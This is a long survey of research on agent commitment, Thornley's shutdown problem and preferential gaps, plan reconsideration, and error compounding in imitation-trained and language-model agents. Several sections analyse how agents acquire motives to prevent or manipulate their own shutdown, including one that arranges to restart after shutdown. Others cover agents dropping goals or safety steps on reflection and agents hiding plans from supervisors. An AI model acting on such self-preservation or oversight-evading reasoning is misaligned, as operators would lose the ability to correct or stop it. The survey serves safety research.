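Suppose Alice would settle on a p of 20%. A normal predictor can foresee that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So it dares, and it gains by making her aware of that possibility, while she gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded Alice would have got.

She cannot prevent this without paying for it elsewhere. When the predictor dares, she can't tell whether it is crazy or is a normal one taking advantage of her, so she needs a single response to both:

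| Response to a dare | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected utility if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only daring stops a normal predictor from exploiting her, but the prior she now accepts makes swerving the only optimal response. If p is below 1/10, daring is also optimal by that prior, so the conflict disappears.

Macé and colleagues define one version of open-mindedness for each aim. The first always adopts the policy that is optimal under the revised prior. The second does the same unless that would let an opponent exploit the agent, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before the awareness growth. They prefer the first version, and Alice's expected payoff supports that preference. Swerving instead of daring loses her 1 unit with probability 80% and saves her 9 with probability 20%, for an average gain of 1.

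In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that Alice gives up no expected value by the prior she believes she should have had. That is a fair answer if she arrives at p by a sound method. But an opponent who can make an agent consider a new possibility can probably also influence how likely the agent thinks it is, and here the opponent only has to raise that estimate above 10%. A language-model agent that reads web pages and e-mails sees many suggestions from strangers. How safe it is for such an agent to reopen its commitments depends largely on how it sets its priors, which the theory takes as given.

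An open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would do so only if staying open-minded takes more computation or could lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse, or if other agents respond better to a closed-minded policy, perhaps because they can simulate it more easily.

### Can an updateless agent learn?

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) carries the idea further, starting with a repeated version of a standard puzzle for updateless decision theory (UDT). A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid in the first case. Under the prior, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing that it lost the toss. In Demski's version,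 Omega returns the next week and asks again, based on the same toss. The prior hasn't changed, so the calculation gives the same result, even though the agent has known for a week how the coin landed.

Several commenters were happy to keep paying, and Demski conceded that the example persuades mainly people who already share the intuition. A second example from the same discussion makes the problem clearer. An AI system doesn't know whether it should value puppies or rainbows. It gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, and it will find out which is true before it acts. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter. The policy "find out, then make the right one" has an expected utility of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95, whereas "make rainbows regardless" has 50, so at this point an updateless agent has no trouble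 learning what to value.

But each hypothesis might also assign value to what happens in the world where the other is true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". If each assigns equal value to both worlds, making rainbows regardless scores 200 under the rainbow hypothesis and 0 under the puppy hypothesis, an average of 100, while finding out first still averages 95. The agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that the puppy hypothesis is true. One reader doubted that such hypotheses make sense. Demski replied that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to rule out without learning.

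This calls for more open-mindedness than the 2023 proposal provides. One of its authors pointed out to Demski that the proposal's agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reconsiders how to set priors. In the puppy example, the agent knew both possibilities from the start.

A related question is whether an agent of this kind would want to remain one. In a 2024 post, Demski described this as only a conjecture for updateless decision theory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results on when expected-utility maximisers, including several updateless kinds, keep their properties over time.

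### Incomplete preferences and the shutdown problem

An agent's earlier choices can also restrict what it can sensibly do later, even if it never committed to anything. This happens to agents with incomplete preferences, and the restrictions are hardest to justify when the agent did not foresee the later choice.

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. An agent can lack a preference because it is *indifferent*, like someone choosing between two envelopes with three dollar bills in each, who will take whichever one gains a fourth. It can also have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, like someone torn between careers as an accountant and as a clown, who may still be torn if the accountant's salary rises by a dollar. An agent with at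 least one preferential gap has incomplete preferences.

Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to build agents that don't interfere with their own shutdown button. A useful agent must have some preferences. If its job is to make money, it prefers a long run that earns $2 to a long run that earns $1. An agent without gaps can be indifferent between at most one of these and a short run, in which someone presses the button early. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it prefers the $2 run to the short run, so it has a motive to prevent shutdown. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it prefers the short run to the $1 run, so it has a motive to cause shutdown. With many possible earnings, almost every comparison between a short run and a long one gives it a reason to manipulate the button.

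Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have a preferential gap between every pair of runs of different lengths. Such an agent won't give anything up to make an early shutdown more or less likely, and its operators can ensure that interfering with the shutdown button always requires it to give something up. Thornley adds a principle for choices under uncertainty and suggests a training method that lowers the agent's reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length.

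### A rule for agents with gaps

Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to make it easy to cheat. Suppose the agent expects a long $2 run. Someone offers to exchange this for a short run, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between the two. It may then accept a long $1 run in exchange for the short one for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it loses a dollar even though its preferences allowed each one.

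Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, offers a rule that prevents this, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on a rule for single choices from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, an agent discards every option that is worse than another, then discards anything it considers exactly as good as a discarded option. Under Petersen's rule, the agent may follow a plan if the plan survives Bradley's test among the plans now available, and if the agent did not rule it out earlier while allowing another plan that also survives now.

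If the agent foresees both exchanges, it starts with three possible runs: long $2, short, and long $1. It rules out the long $1 run at once because the long $2 run is better. It may still accept the first exchange, but it must then refuse the second. Its past choices matter only as a tie-breaker, so the rule never makes it act against a preference.

Petersen proves that an agent that uses this rule and foresees its whole decision tree never follows a plan when it could have followed one it prefers. Any plan it finds acceptable at the start stays acceptable as it proceeds, and it never later accepts a continuation that it would have rejected at the start. The proofs assume that the agent's preferences don't change and contain no cycles that would let someone exploit it. If there are chance events, the proofs for a naive agent, but not for a sophisticated one, also assume that the agent's plans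 for after an event don't change the event's probability. The toxin puzzle violates this assumption.

### Trammelling

The agent that took the short run will now reliably refuse the long $1 run, although it has no preference between the two. After enough such choices, it might behave as if its preferences were complete and so have a motive to manipulate the button after all. Petersen calls this worry *trammelling*.

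For decision trees that the agent foresees, Petersen answers this with an argument, written with Eric Chen, rather than a theorem. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay. Similarly, the agent that refuses the long $1 run is carrying out one of several plans that were acceptable at the start, and the long $1 run was not one of them.

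This answer fails when the second choice was unforeseen, because the agent had no plan for it. Suppose the agent chooses a long run over a short run that earns $2. It then discovers that it could still switch to a short run that earns $1. Taken by itself, the new choice has a gap between its two options, so either should be acceptable. But the agent has already passed up a better short run. An extended version of the rule, which covers the old and new trees together, requires it to refuse the switch, so it now reliably chooses to keep running over shutting down.

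Petersen proves that such effects have a limit. If the discovery only adds new ways of reaching the old results, there is no trammelling. If it brings new results within reach, one can sort all possible results into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes. However many choices the agent faces, its choice stays open between the best results in each class, so there is at least one open result for each class. The theorem assumes transitive preferences and leaves out chance events.

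For Thornley's purposes, each class is a shutdown time. Two shutdown times with a hundred possible earnings each make 200 possible runs, and the theorem guarantees an open choice between 2 of them. The true number may be much higher, and Petersen thinks we want the gap between the best runs for each time. But an agent in an unfamiliar situation often can't get the best run, and in the example above the trammelling affected a second-best one.

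### Would the agent complete its own preferences?

Petersen wrote in answer to Wentworth and Lorell, who had argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with gaps have an incentive to get rid of them. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and receive random offers to change its topping. Either can veto a change. Their utilities include these:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
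| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David, as a pair, prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better with a contract under which John gives up his veto with some probability, which makes anchovy more frequent, and David gives up his with some other probability, which makes it less frequent. If they choose the probabilities so that these effects cancel, the only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both want. But wherever the contract removes the vetoes, it also fills in the gaps in their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with gaps like these would also commit itself to more complete preferences. If so, Thornley's agent would not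 keep the gaps its designers gave it.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a weakness in their example. John and David ignore the future when they accept or veto a change, yet think ahead when they sign the contract. Petersen builds on this in the comments, arguing that the pair lose out because they look only one step ahead and keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative. On Petersen's account, an agent that foresaw both changes and followed Dynamic Strong Maximality would not settle for mushroom when it could reach pepperoni, and it would need no contract. Thornley also notes that Wentworth and Lorell define a lack of preference differently. Their agent refuses to trade in either direction when it has no preference, whereas Thornley's sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other.

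Below Petersen's post, a critic whom others address as John, presumably Wentworth, argued that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the start. The agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete, and that plan may be one that stops anyone pressing the button. He wrote that shutdown depends on how the agent behaves, regardless of whether other plans were also permissible. Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that the rest of Thornley's proposal has to make it safe. Designers need the gaps in the agent's preferences so that it has no reason to favour one shutdown time over another when it first compares its plans.

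Another commenter described an agent that can get from its current situation to a better one of the same class only by passing through a different class. For instance, it might let itself be shut down after arranging to restart later in more favourable conditions. Refusing would mean giving up a guaranteed gain, so the rule requires the agent to leave its current situation, despite the gap in its preferences between the two classes. Petersen replied that the agent could still stop at the intermediate stage or go on to the better one, and has no reason to favour either. That is true, but the rule still requires the first step, which in this case is a shutdown that the agent has arranged to undo. It is unclear whether Thornley's other conditions would prevent this, since Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of them would behave.

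## How often should an agent reconsider its plan, and which parts should stay fixed?

The rules discussed so far for choosing and revising plans let an agent compare complete plans at any point. But the comparison takes time, and the world keeps changing meanwhile. An agent would rarely finish anything if it reconsidered every decision after every observation, but if it never reconsidered, it would keep copying the listed tables and leave the loyalty points behind.

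### Plans as filters

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed an agent around this limit. Its plans reduce how much it has to reason in two ways. First, they give it specific problems to solve, so an agent that intends to make a backup only has to work out where to put it. Second, a "compatibility filter" discards any option that conflicts with the agent's plans before the agent spends time weighing it.

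With this filter alone, the agent would ignore every surprise that didn't fit its plans. A "filter override" therefore runs alongside it and lets a conflicting option through if that option meets conditions the designer has set. The agent then suspends the conflicting part of its plan and compares it with the option, and may well keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when the override makes it reconsider and *bold* when it carries on, and they use a repair robot called Rosie to show that either can be a mistake. Rosie sets out to replace the picture tube in a broken display. If she arrives and finds that someone has turned the contrast down, she should reconsider, because turning it up is far cheaper than installing a new tube. If she finds instead that the old tube is repairable, repair may be slightly better than replacement, but comparing the two is so complicated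 that she would do better to replace the tube as planned and go on to her next job. So an agent can be behaving sensibly even when it takes an option that it would have rejected on reflection.

An override is a rule that triggers reconsideration of a plan, and none can be right every time. To trigger reconsideration exactly when it would lead to a worthwhile change, the rule would need the result of the deliberation it is meant to save. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, adds that comparing the overall desirability of the old and new options doesn't solve this, because that comparison is most of deliberation. He proposes triggering reconsideration when a conflicting option beats the current one by a set margin on any single feature that the agent can assess with almost no computation, such as distance or payoff.

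This takes little computation, but it looks only for better alternatives. A plan can also fail because one of its assumptions was false, even when the agent sees no better alternative. Bratman and colleagues listed monitoring existing plans in light of new beliefs as a separate design problem and left it open.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for testing such designs. The agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while obstacles block its way and new holes appear at random. In the paper's version of the override, the agent reconsiders when a new hole is worth more than its current target by some margin. Raising that margin shifts the agent from cautious to bold.

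Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered their plans at different intervals. The cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, an intermediate agent after a fixed number of ticks, and the bold agent only after finishing its current plan. According to Cariani, the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time on deliberation, and the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

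Cariani expects an override that responds to what has changed to work better than any fixed schedule for reconsidering. He prefers to call an agent that never reconsiders "stubborn" rather than "bold". The agents in these experiments could reconsider only which hole to fill and how. They could not give up the goal of scoring points, so the experiments don't show how often an agent should reconsider its goals.

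### A model of the checking interval

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why the speed of change matters. Suppose an agent checks its plan every k steps, and each check costs c. Changes that upset the plan arrive with probability q per step, and each step on which a change goes unnoticed costs w. Checking costs c/k per step. A change arrives, on average, halfway between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for about k/2 steps and costs wk/2. The total cost per step is therefore about

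c/k + qwk/2

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/k² + qw/2, to zero gives the best interval, k = √(2c/(qw)). With c = 1, q = 0.02 and w = 1, the best interval is √100 = 10 steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of unnoticed changes | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
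| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

If the interval is twice or half as long as the best one, the total loss is only a quarter higher, so a designer needs only a rough estimate of q. Because of the square root, the best rate of checking doubles when the world changes four times as fast.

The interval should also depend on what the agent is about to do. A mistake is easy to repair while the migration agent copies records, but not once it has shut down the old server. If w rises from 1 to 100 for steps like the shutdown, the best interval falls from 10 steps to 1, so the agent should check before each of them. The time a check takes can vary as well. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that the text a language model must read before replanning grows as a task goes on, which makes each call slower. If this quadruples c over a long run, the best interval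 doubles.

In the model, a change goes unnoticed until the next check. If every change set off a free alarm, the agent could wait for the alarm before replanning, and its loss would be qc = 0.02 per step instead of 0.20. But real alarms miss some changes. If this one missed a quarter of all changes, unnoticed changes would occur with probability 0.005 per step, and the agent should still check every 20 steps.

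### How often language models should replan

In ReAct, a common way to run a language-model agent, the model reasons before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, compared this with planning less often. They told Llama-3.3-70B to write a new plan at every step, every two, four, eight or more steps, or never. The agent played Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, and in a separate task searched a graph while seeing only the part around it. In both tasks, over a hundred random starts each, it did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency.

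Replanning itself did harm. Lack of time doesn't explain the result, because neither environment changes until the agent moves. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path the most, which suggests that its successive plans sent it in different directions. Paglieri and colleagues say this instability grows with the frequency of replanning and shrinks with the quality of the plans. If they are right, a better planner can replan more often without doing worse, and the best frequency for a model released in 2024 may be too low for its successors.

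Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then learned by trial and error, with a penalty for the length of its plans. It scored slightly higher than the larger model in Crafter (0.387 against 0.379) while producing 85% less text. Without the imitation stage, a model that could plan and learned by trial and error did worse than one that never planned.

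Planning once can be enough when the environment doesn't change. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) gave four language models about 3,000 questions that required several look-ups in a knowledge base or in Wikipedia. Some agents chose each look-up after seeing the result of the last. Others wrote the whole plan at the start and replanned only if a look-up failed. The agents that planned at the start were about as accurate as the others and used a third to a half as much text. Otani and colleagues limit this conclusion to well-defined tasks and say that planning step by step may still be better for exploratory or fast-changing ones.

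An alarm that responds only to failures would not have helped the migration agent. The agent would copy every table in the inventory without getting an error message, and the loyalty points would stay on the old server. An agent needs another trigger to notice a false assumption that causes no failure.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built such a trigger for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Their agent estimates the probability of each job its partner might be doing. If the partner's recent movements would have been very unlikely given the agent's best guess, the agent stops what it is doing and replans. It runs this test before updating its guess, because the updated guess would explain the movements and hide the contradiction. To avoid reacting to a single odd movement, it replans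 only if the old guess was also stable and confident.

The trigger reduced the share of decisions in which the agent knew what its partner was doing but still carried on with the wrong job. An agent can therefore have correct beliefs and an outdated plan, so a correct answer about what is going on does not show that the agent will act on it. Simpler triggers could match the agent's score, but only by making it replan more than 100 times per game, roughly a hundred times as often as with this trigger.

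Consulting a model only when needed similarly reduces the number of calls in robotics. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports on three models that control a robot arm. Consulting a vision-language model every five steps took between 57 and 110 calls per episode, while consulting it only when progress stalled or something went wrong took between 0.2 and 2. Between 34% and 61% of the episodes with at least one triggered call ended in success. These rates exclude episodes in which something went wrong but no call was triggered, which matter most for safety. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) treats the right interval as an open problem and recommends measuring reaction delay and wasted actions as well as success.

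### Which parts the agent may reopen

All these experiments test when an agent should change its steps, assuming that its goal stays fixed. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) worry that the goal and the steps might not stay separate. They picture an agent's plan as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its current action at the bottom. "Stepping back" means discarding some of the lower items and planning again from what is left. By their criterion, the agent should step back if replanning from some item in the stack, using everything it now knows, would change its immediate priority.

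Suppose the migration agent's stack reads "move all the customer data", then "copy it table by table", then "copy the orders table". The agent learns that the old server can export everything in a single file. If it keeps the top two items and replans the rest, it still copies the orders table next. If it keeps only the top item, it starts the export instead, so it should replan everything below the top item. Replanning before it learned about the export would have led to the same action as before, and waiting longer wastes work on a plan it will drop.

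The danger is that the criterion lets an agent reconsider even its highest-level aims. Lucassen and colleagues distinguish strategies that an agent should be able to abandon from those whose abandonment may threaten its alignment. If an agent has a high-level aim that it would give up after explicitly reflecting on it, thorough stepping back will eventually lead it to review that aim. The agent could then lose a good goal through the same ability that makes it competent at long tasks.

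Lucassen and colleagues tested whether models step back from an approach that isn't working. They had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solve quadratic equations by factoring, chose equations with no convenient factors, and interrupted the models to ask whether they should switch to the quadratic formula. Another experiment measured how strongly reflection pushes a model to revise its preferences. They report that larger and more capable models stepped back more and had less stable preferences. But the experiments compared only two models, both long since superseded, so they are more useful as a test design than as evidence about current systems.

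In later work by Paglieri and colleagues, trial-and-error learning raised the share of plans that their Crafter agent appropriately discarded from 35% to 41%, as judged by a language model. The plans concerned game tactics, and the game's scoring fixed the goal, so we can't tell from this result whether such training also makes agents more likely to abandon their goals.

An item's place in the stack also doesn't reliably show whether the agent may drop it. For example, "get approval before deleting" is a small step near the bottom of a plan, so an agent that replans from "free up space on the old server" could leave it out as a detail of the old plan. A designer can guard against this by including the goal and the rules, word for word, in every round of replanning and letting the agent rewrite only the steps. The Mars rover's scheduler treats its mandatory activities similarly.

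### When the fixed parts conflict

Keeping the rules fixed doesn't help when no available action satisfies all of them. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, sort such cases by cause. Two rules may contradict each other outright, which designers can often discover in advance. Rules that are compatible in principle can also conflict in a particular situation because time or fuel runs short, obeying one makes it impossible to obey another, or the agent doesn't know enough. Jones and colleagues think designers cannot anticipate all of these situational conflicts.

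In one simulation by Jones and colleagues, an autonomous ship has urgent orders to return to port when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. It has enough fuel to go back 10 nautical miles and still reach port, but the sailor may be up to 15 miles away. Over 1,000 runs, a policy that weighs the value of a rescue against the value of returning on time does well at both. In some runs, though, the ship spots the sailor and then leaves them behind to return to port. Jones and colleagues point out that people treat rescue as a duty once they have seen the person. A policy that gives up the search when fuel runs low, but never leaves a sailor it has spotted, does almost as well overall. Whether rescue or return should take priority therefore depends on whether the ship has already spotted the sailor, which a fixed ranking of the two would miss.

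In another of their cases, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the drone ship can reach only one. A ranking cannot decide which ship to help, because all four fall under the same standing order. The agent has to calculate instead, and it prevents the largest losses when it considers both the likely ransom and its chance of arriving in time.

Jones and colleagues did not ask people what they would decide in these situations, so their claims about human expectations depend on how plausible the examples are. Their proposed procedure begins sensibly, though, by requiring the agent to recognise that a conflict is new before it acts on its existing policy. A software agent can then often wait, which a ship low on fuel cannot do. If the loyalty-points table turns out to contain card numbers, the goal of moving all the customer data conflicts with the rule against opening payment data.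 Asking the operator takes an hour, and while it waits the agent does not need to decide which of the two takes priority.

### Is a steadier agent safer?

Lucassen and colleagues call an agent's alignment reflectively stable if the agent would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. Other things being equal, they prefer stable alignment because it rules out cases where an agent has good goals but chooses to remove them. Consistent behavior also makes faults easier to find. If an agent breaks a rule every time it meets a certain state, one test in that state is enough to reveal the fault, but if it does so only 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it.

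But if nobody tests that state, the steady agent will break the rule every time and the erratic one only occasionally. An agent that plans ahead and steadily holds a wrong goal also has a reason to stop people from changing it. Lucassen and colleagues recall that early researchers found no utility function that led an agent to do useful work and was both reflectively stable and indifferent to shutdown. They consider it unclear how practical Thornley's preferential gaps are as a remedy.

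The two arguments conflict only if a steady agent must resist everyone, including its operator. An agent could keep its goal despite its own second thoughts and e-mails from strangers, and still give it up when its operator says so. There is a little evidence that steady execution can help people direct an agent. When Paglieri and colleagues replaced their trained agent's plans with plans written by a person, the agent followed them more reliably than less trained versions did. It also collected diamonds, the last achievement in the game, which it had never managed alone. A game agent has no stake in keeping its own plan, so this is a weak test of whether a capable system would accept correction.

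The same experiments suggest how a supervisor could lose this kind of control, since a supervisor can only replace a plan that the agent writes down. With a higher penalty on plan length, the agent wrote fewer plans and played almost as well, apparently because it had learned to do without the text.

The case for keeping something fixed thus seems strongest for rules that people have tested and for the agent's readiness to accept correction, and weakest for a goal that no one has checked in unfamiliar conditions. For the migration agent, the first thing to settle is whose messages can change its goal. If the set of people with that authority can change during a task, a stranger's e-mail may be enough to redirect the agent, even if everything else stays fixed.

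## What does a trained policy do in states its training did not cover?

A neural network computes an output for any input in the right format, so a trained agent has a policy even for states that nobody thought of while building it. Training settles only part of that policy. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs suit the training examples. Inputs that closely resemble the examples usually produce similar outputs. But many different settings of the weights fit the examples equally well and give different actions for inputs that are less like the examples.

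According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), when an agent learns by copying an expert, a good fit to the demonstrations guarantees only that the agent matches the expert around the expert's own trajectories. The agent's own mistakes can take it to states the expert never visited. It can also leave the familiar region without making a mistake, because the world differs from the training environment. Both are forms of distribution shift, but they need different remedies.

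### How errors add up over a long run

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and each step is independent of the others, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a formula for how long a run can be before the chance of completing it without a mistake falls to s. The length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the probability that each step succeeds. At 99% accuracy per step, half of all runs contain a mistake after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps to reach that point, so raising accuracy by less than one percentage point allows runs ten times as long at the same success rate.

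The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that a single mistake ruins the run. Real agents can do better than it predicts if they notice a failed command and try again, or worse if one mistake makes the next more likely.

An agent trained to imitate an expert can, at worst, get every remaining step wrong after its first mistake, because that mistake may put it in a state that no demonstration covers. If it makes mistakes at a rate of ε on the states the expert visits, a task of T steps gives it T chances to make that first mistake. Each can lead to as many as T wrong steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach about T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10 mistakes, leaving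 out constants, compared with Tε = 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

One mistake can lead to many more. If an agent must keep repeating a yes-or-no value and sees only its own last output, one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. By a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from Kääriäinen, such an agent with an error rate of 0.001 can produce an average of 4.7 wrong outputs in 100 steps, although it slips only 0.1 times on average.

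Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. This way, the expert also teaches the learner what to do in the states that its own mistakes produce.

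The new bound is uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always recover in one step, u is 1 and the bound in the example is 0.1. If recovery takes five steps, u is 5 and the bound is 0.5. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. DAgger can help the migration agent recover from mistakes like copying a table twice, but not from deleting the only copy of a table, because the expert couldn't restore it either.

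### Is quadratic growth inevitable?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the error of plain imitation need not grow with the square of the task's length. The paper studied training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Developers use the same loss to train language models to predict text.

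The older argument multiplies the error rate per step by the number of steps to bound the chance that a run contains any mistake. Foster and colleagues bound this chance directly. Until the imitator first disagrees with the expert, the two are producing the same run, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same on the imitator's runs as on the expert's. Training on the expert's runs therefore controls it on both. When the expert's choices involve no randomness, the imitator's expected loss of reward is at most of the order of

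R × log|Π| / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the most reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. The length of the task doesn't appear. If a run earns one point for finishing the job, a longer job needs no more demonstrations. But if every step can earn a point, R equals the number of steps and the loss grows in proportion to length.

This result holds only if the agent uses the same network at every step, or at least shares most of its parameters between steps, and if the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the expert sometimes chooses at random and every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the task's length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the task.

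Often the network cannot represent the expert's policy exactly, for instance when developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training such a model to predict one step at a time can again produce a policy whose distance from the expert's grows in proportion to the length of the task, even if the model can represent a policy close to the expert's. Another method avoids this growth in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) found in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that part of this conclusion depends on how one measures distance. By their measure, the error due to the model's limitations does not grow with length, but the error due to limited data still does.

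The problem is harder for robots, because their actions are quantities such as forces and angles, which an imitator never matches exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances would die out if the robot did nothing. In one of their simulations, doing nothing eventually worked better than any learned policy. Committing to several actions at a time reduced the errors, and in theory more varied demonstrations should too. Language-model agents choose from a finite vocabulary, so this result does not directly apply to them.

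### Mistakes in the agent's own transcript

A language-model agent chooses each action based on its whole history, including its own earlier text. A mistake therefore changes the agent's later input even if it changes nothing on the server.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two models that had learned to fix software bugs by imitating it. They summarized the history of each run numerically and measured the gap between the students' histories and Claude's. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing, while separate samples of Claude's own runs stayed close together. Because the measurement compares histories, it doesn't show that the students' decisions got worse.

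Sinha and colleagues tested the decisions with a task that requires no planning. The model has a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At each turn it receives a word and adds the word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

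Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline is not just old errors carried forward. To test whether longer inputs or the mistakes in them caused it, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

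Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more errors after its earlier errors appear in its context. The effect did not weaken as models got larger. A plausible cause is that models are trained to predict likely text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, had made these models less likely to continue a pattern. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. For models without such reasoning, keeping only the most recent turns helped. This works in the adding task because the model needs only the latest total, but it would make the migration agent lose the operator's rules along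 with its old mistakes.

Later work makes it doubtful that reasoning removes the problem in general. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at problems from eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the models' new attempts contained errors structured like the old ones. The effect persisted even when a model had correctly judged the earlier attempt wrong or received outside feedback on it. Special training and cleaning up the context recovered only part of the loss. The tasks may explain the difference from the earlier result. In the earlier task, a wrong total didn't help a model look up the next word, whereas a failed attempt at the same problem gives it a line of reasoning to follow. An agent that retries a failed step also has a failed attempt to follow.

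Some recent results on long tasks are more encouraging. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carries out a calculation through 196 tool calls, each of which depends on the last. At 99% accuracy per step, only 14% of such runs would be flawless. Sampling several answers and comparing them made the arithmetic more reliable. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the model in that experiment sometimes lost track of which round it was on when it had to infer the number, but not when it wrote out a counter. Hiding earlier steps can also make a mistake harder to repair. *LEAD* (2026) therefore isolates the steps of a long task but checks a few steps ahead, which leaves the model enough context to correct itself.

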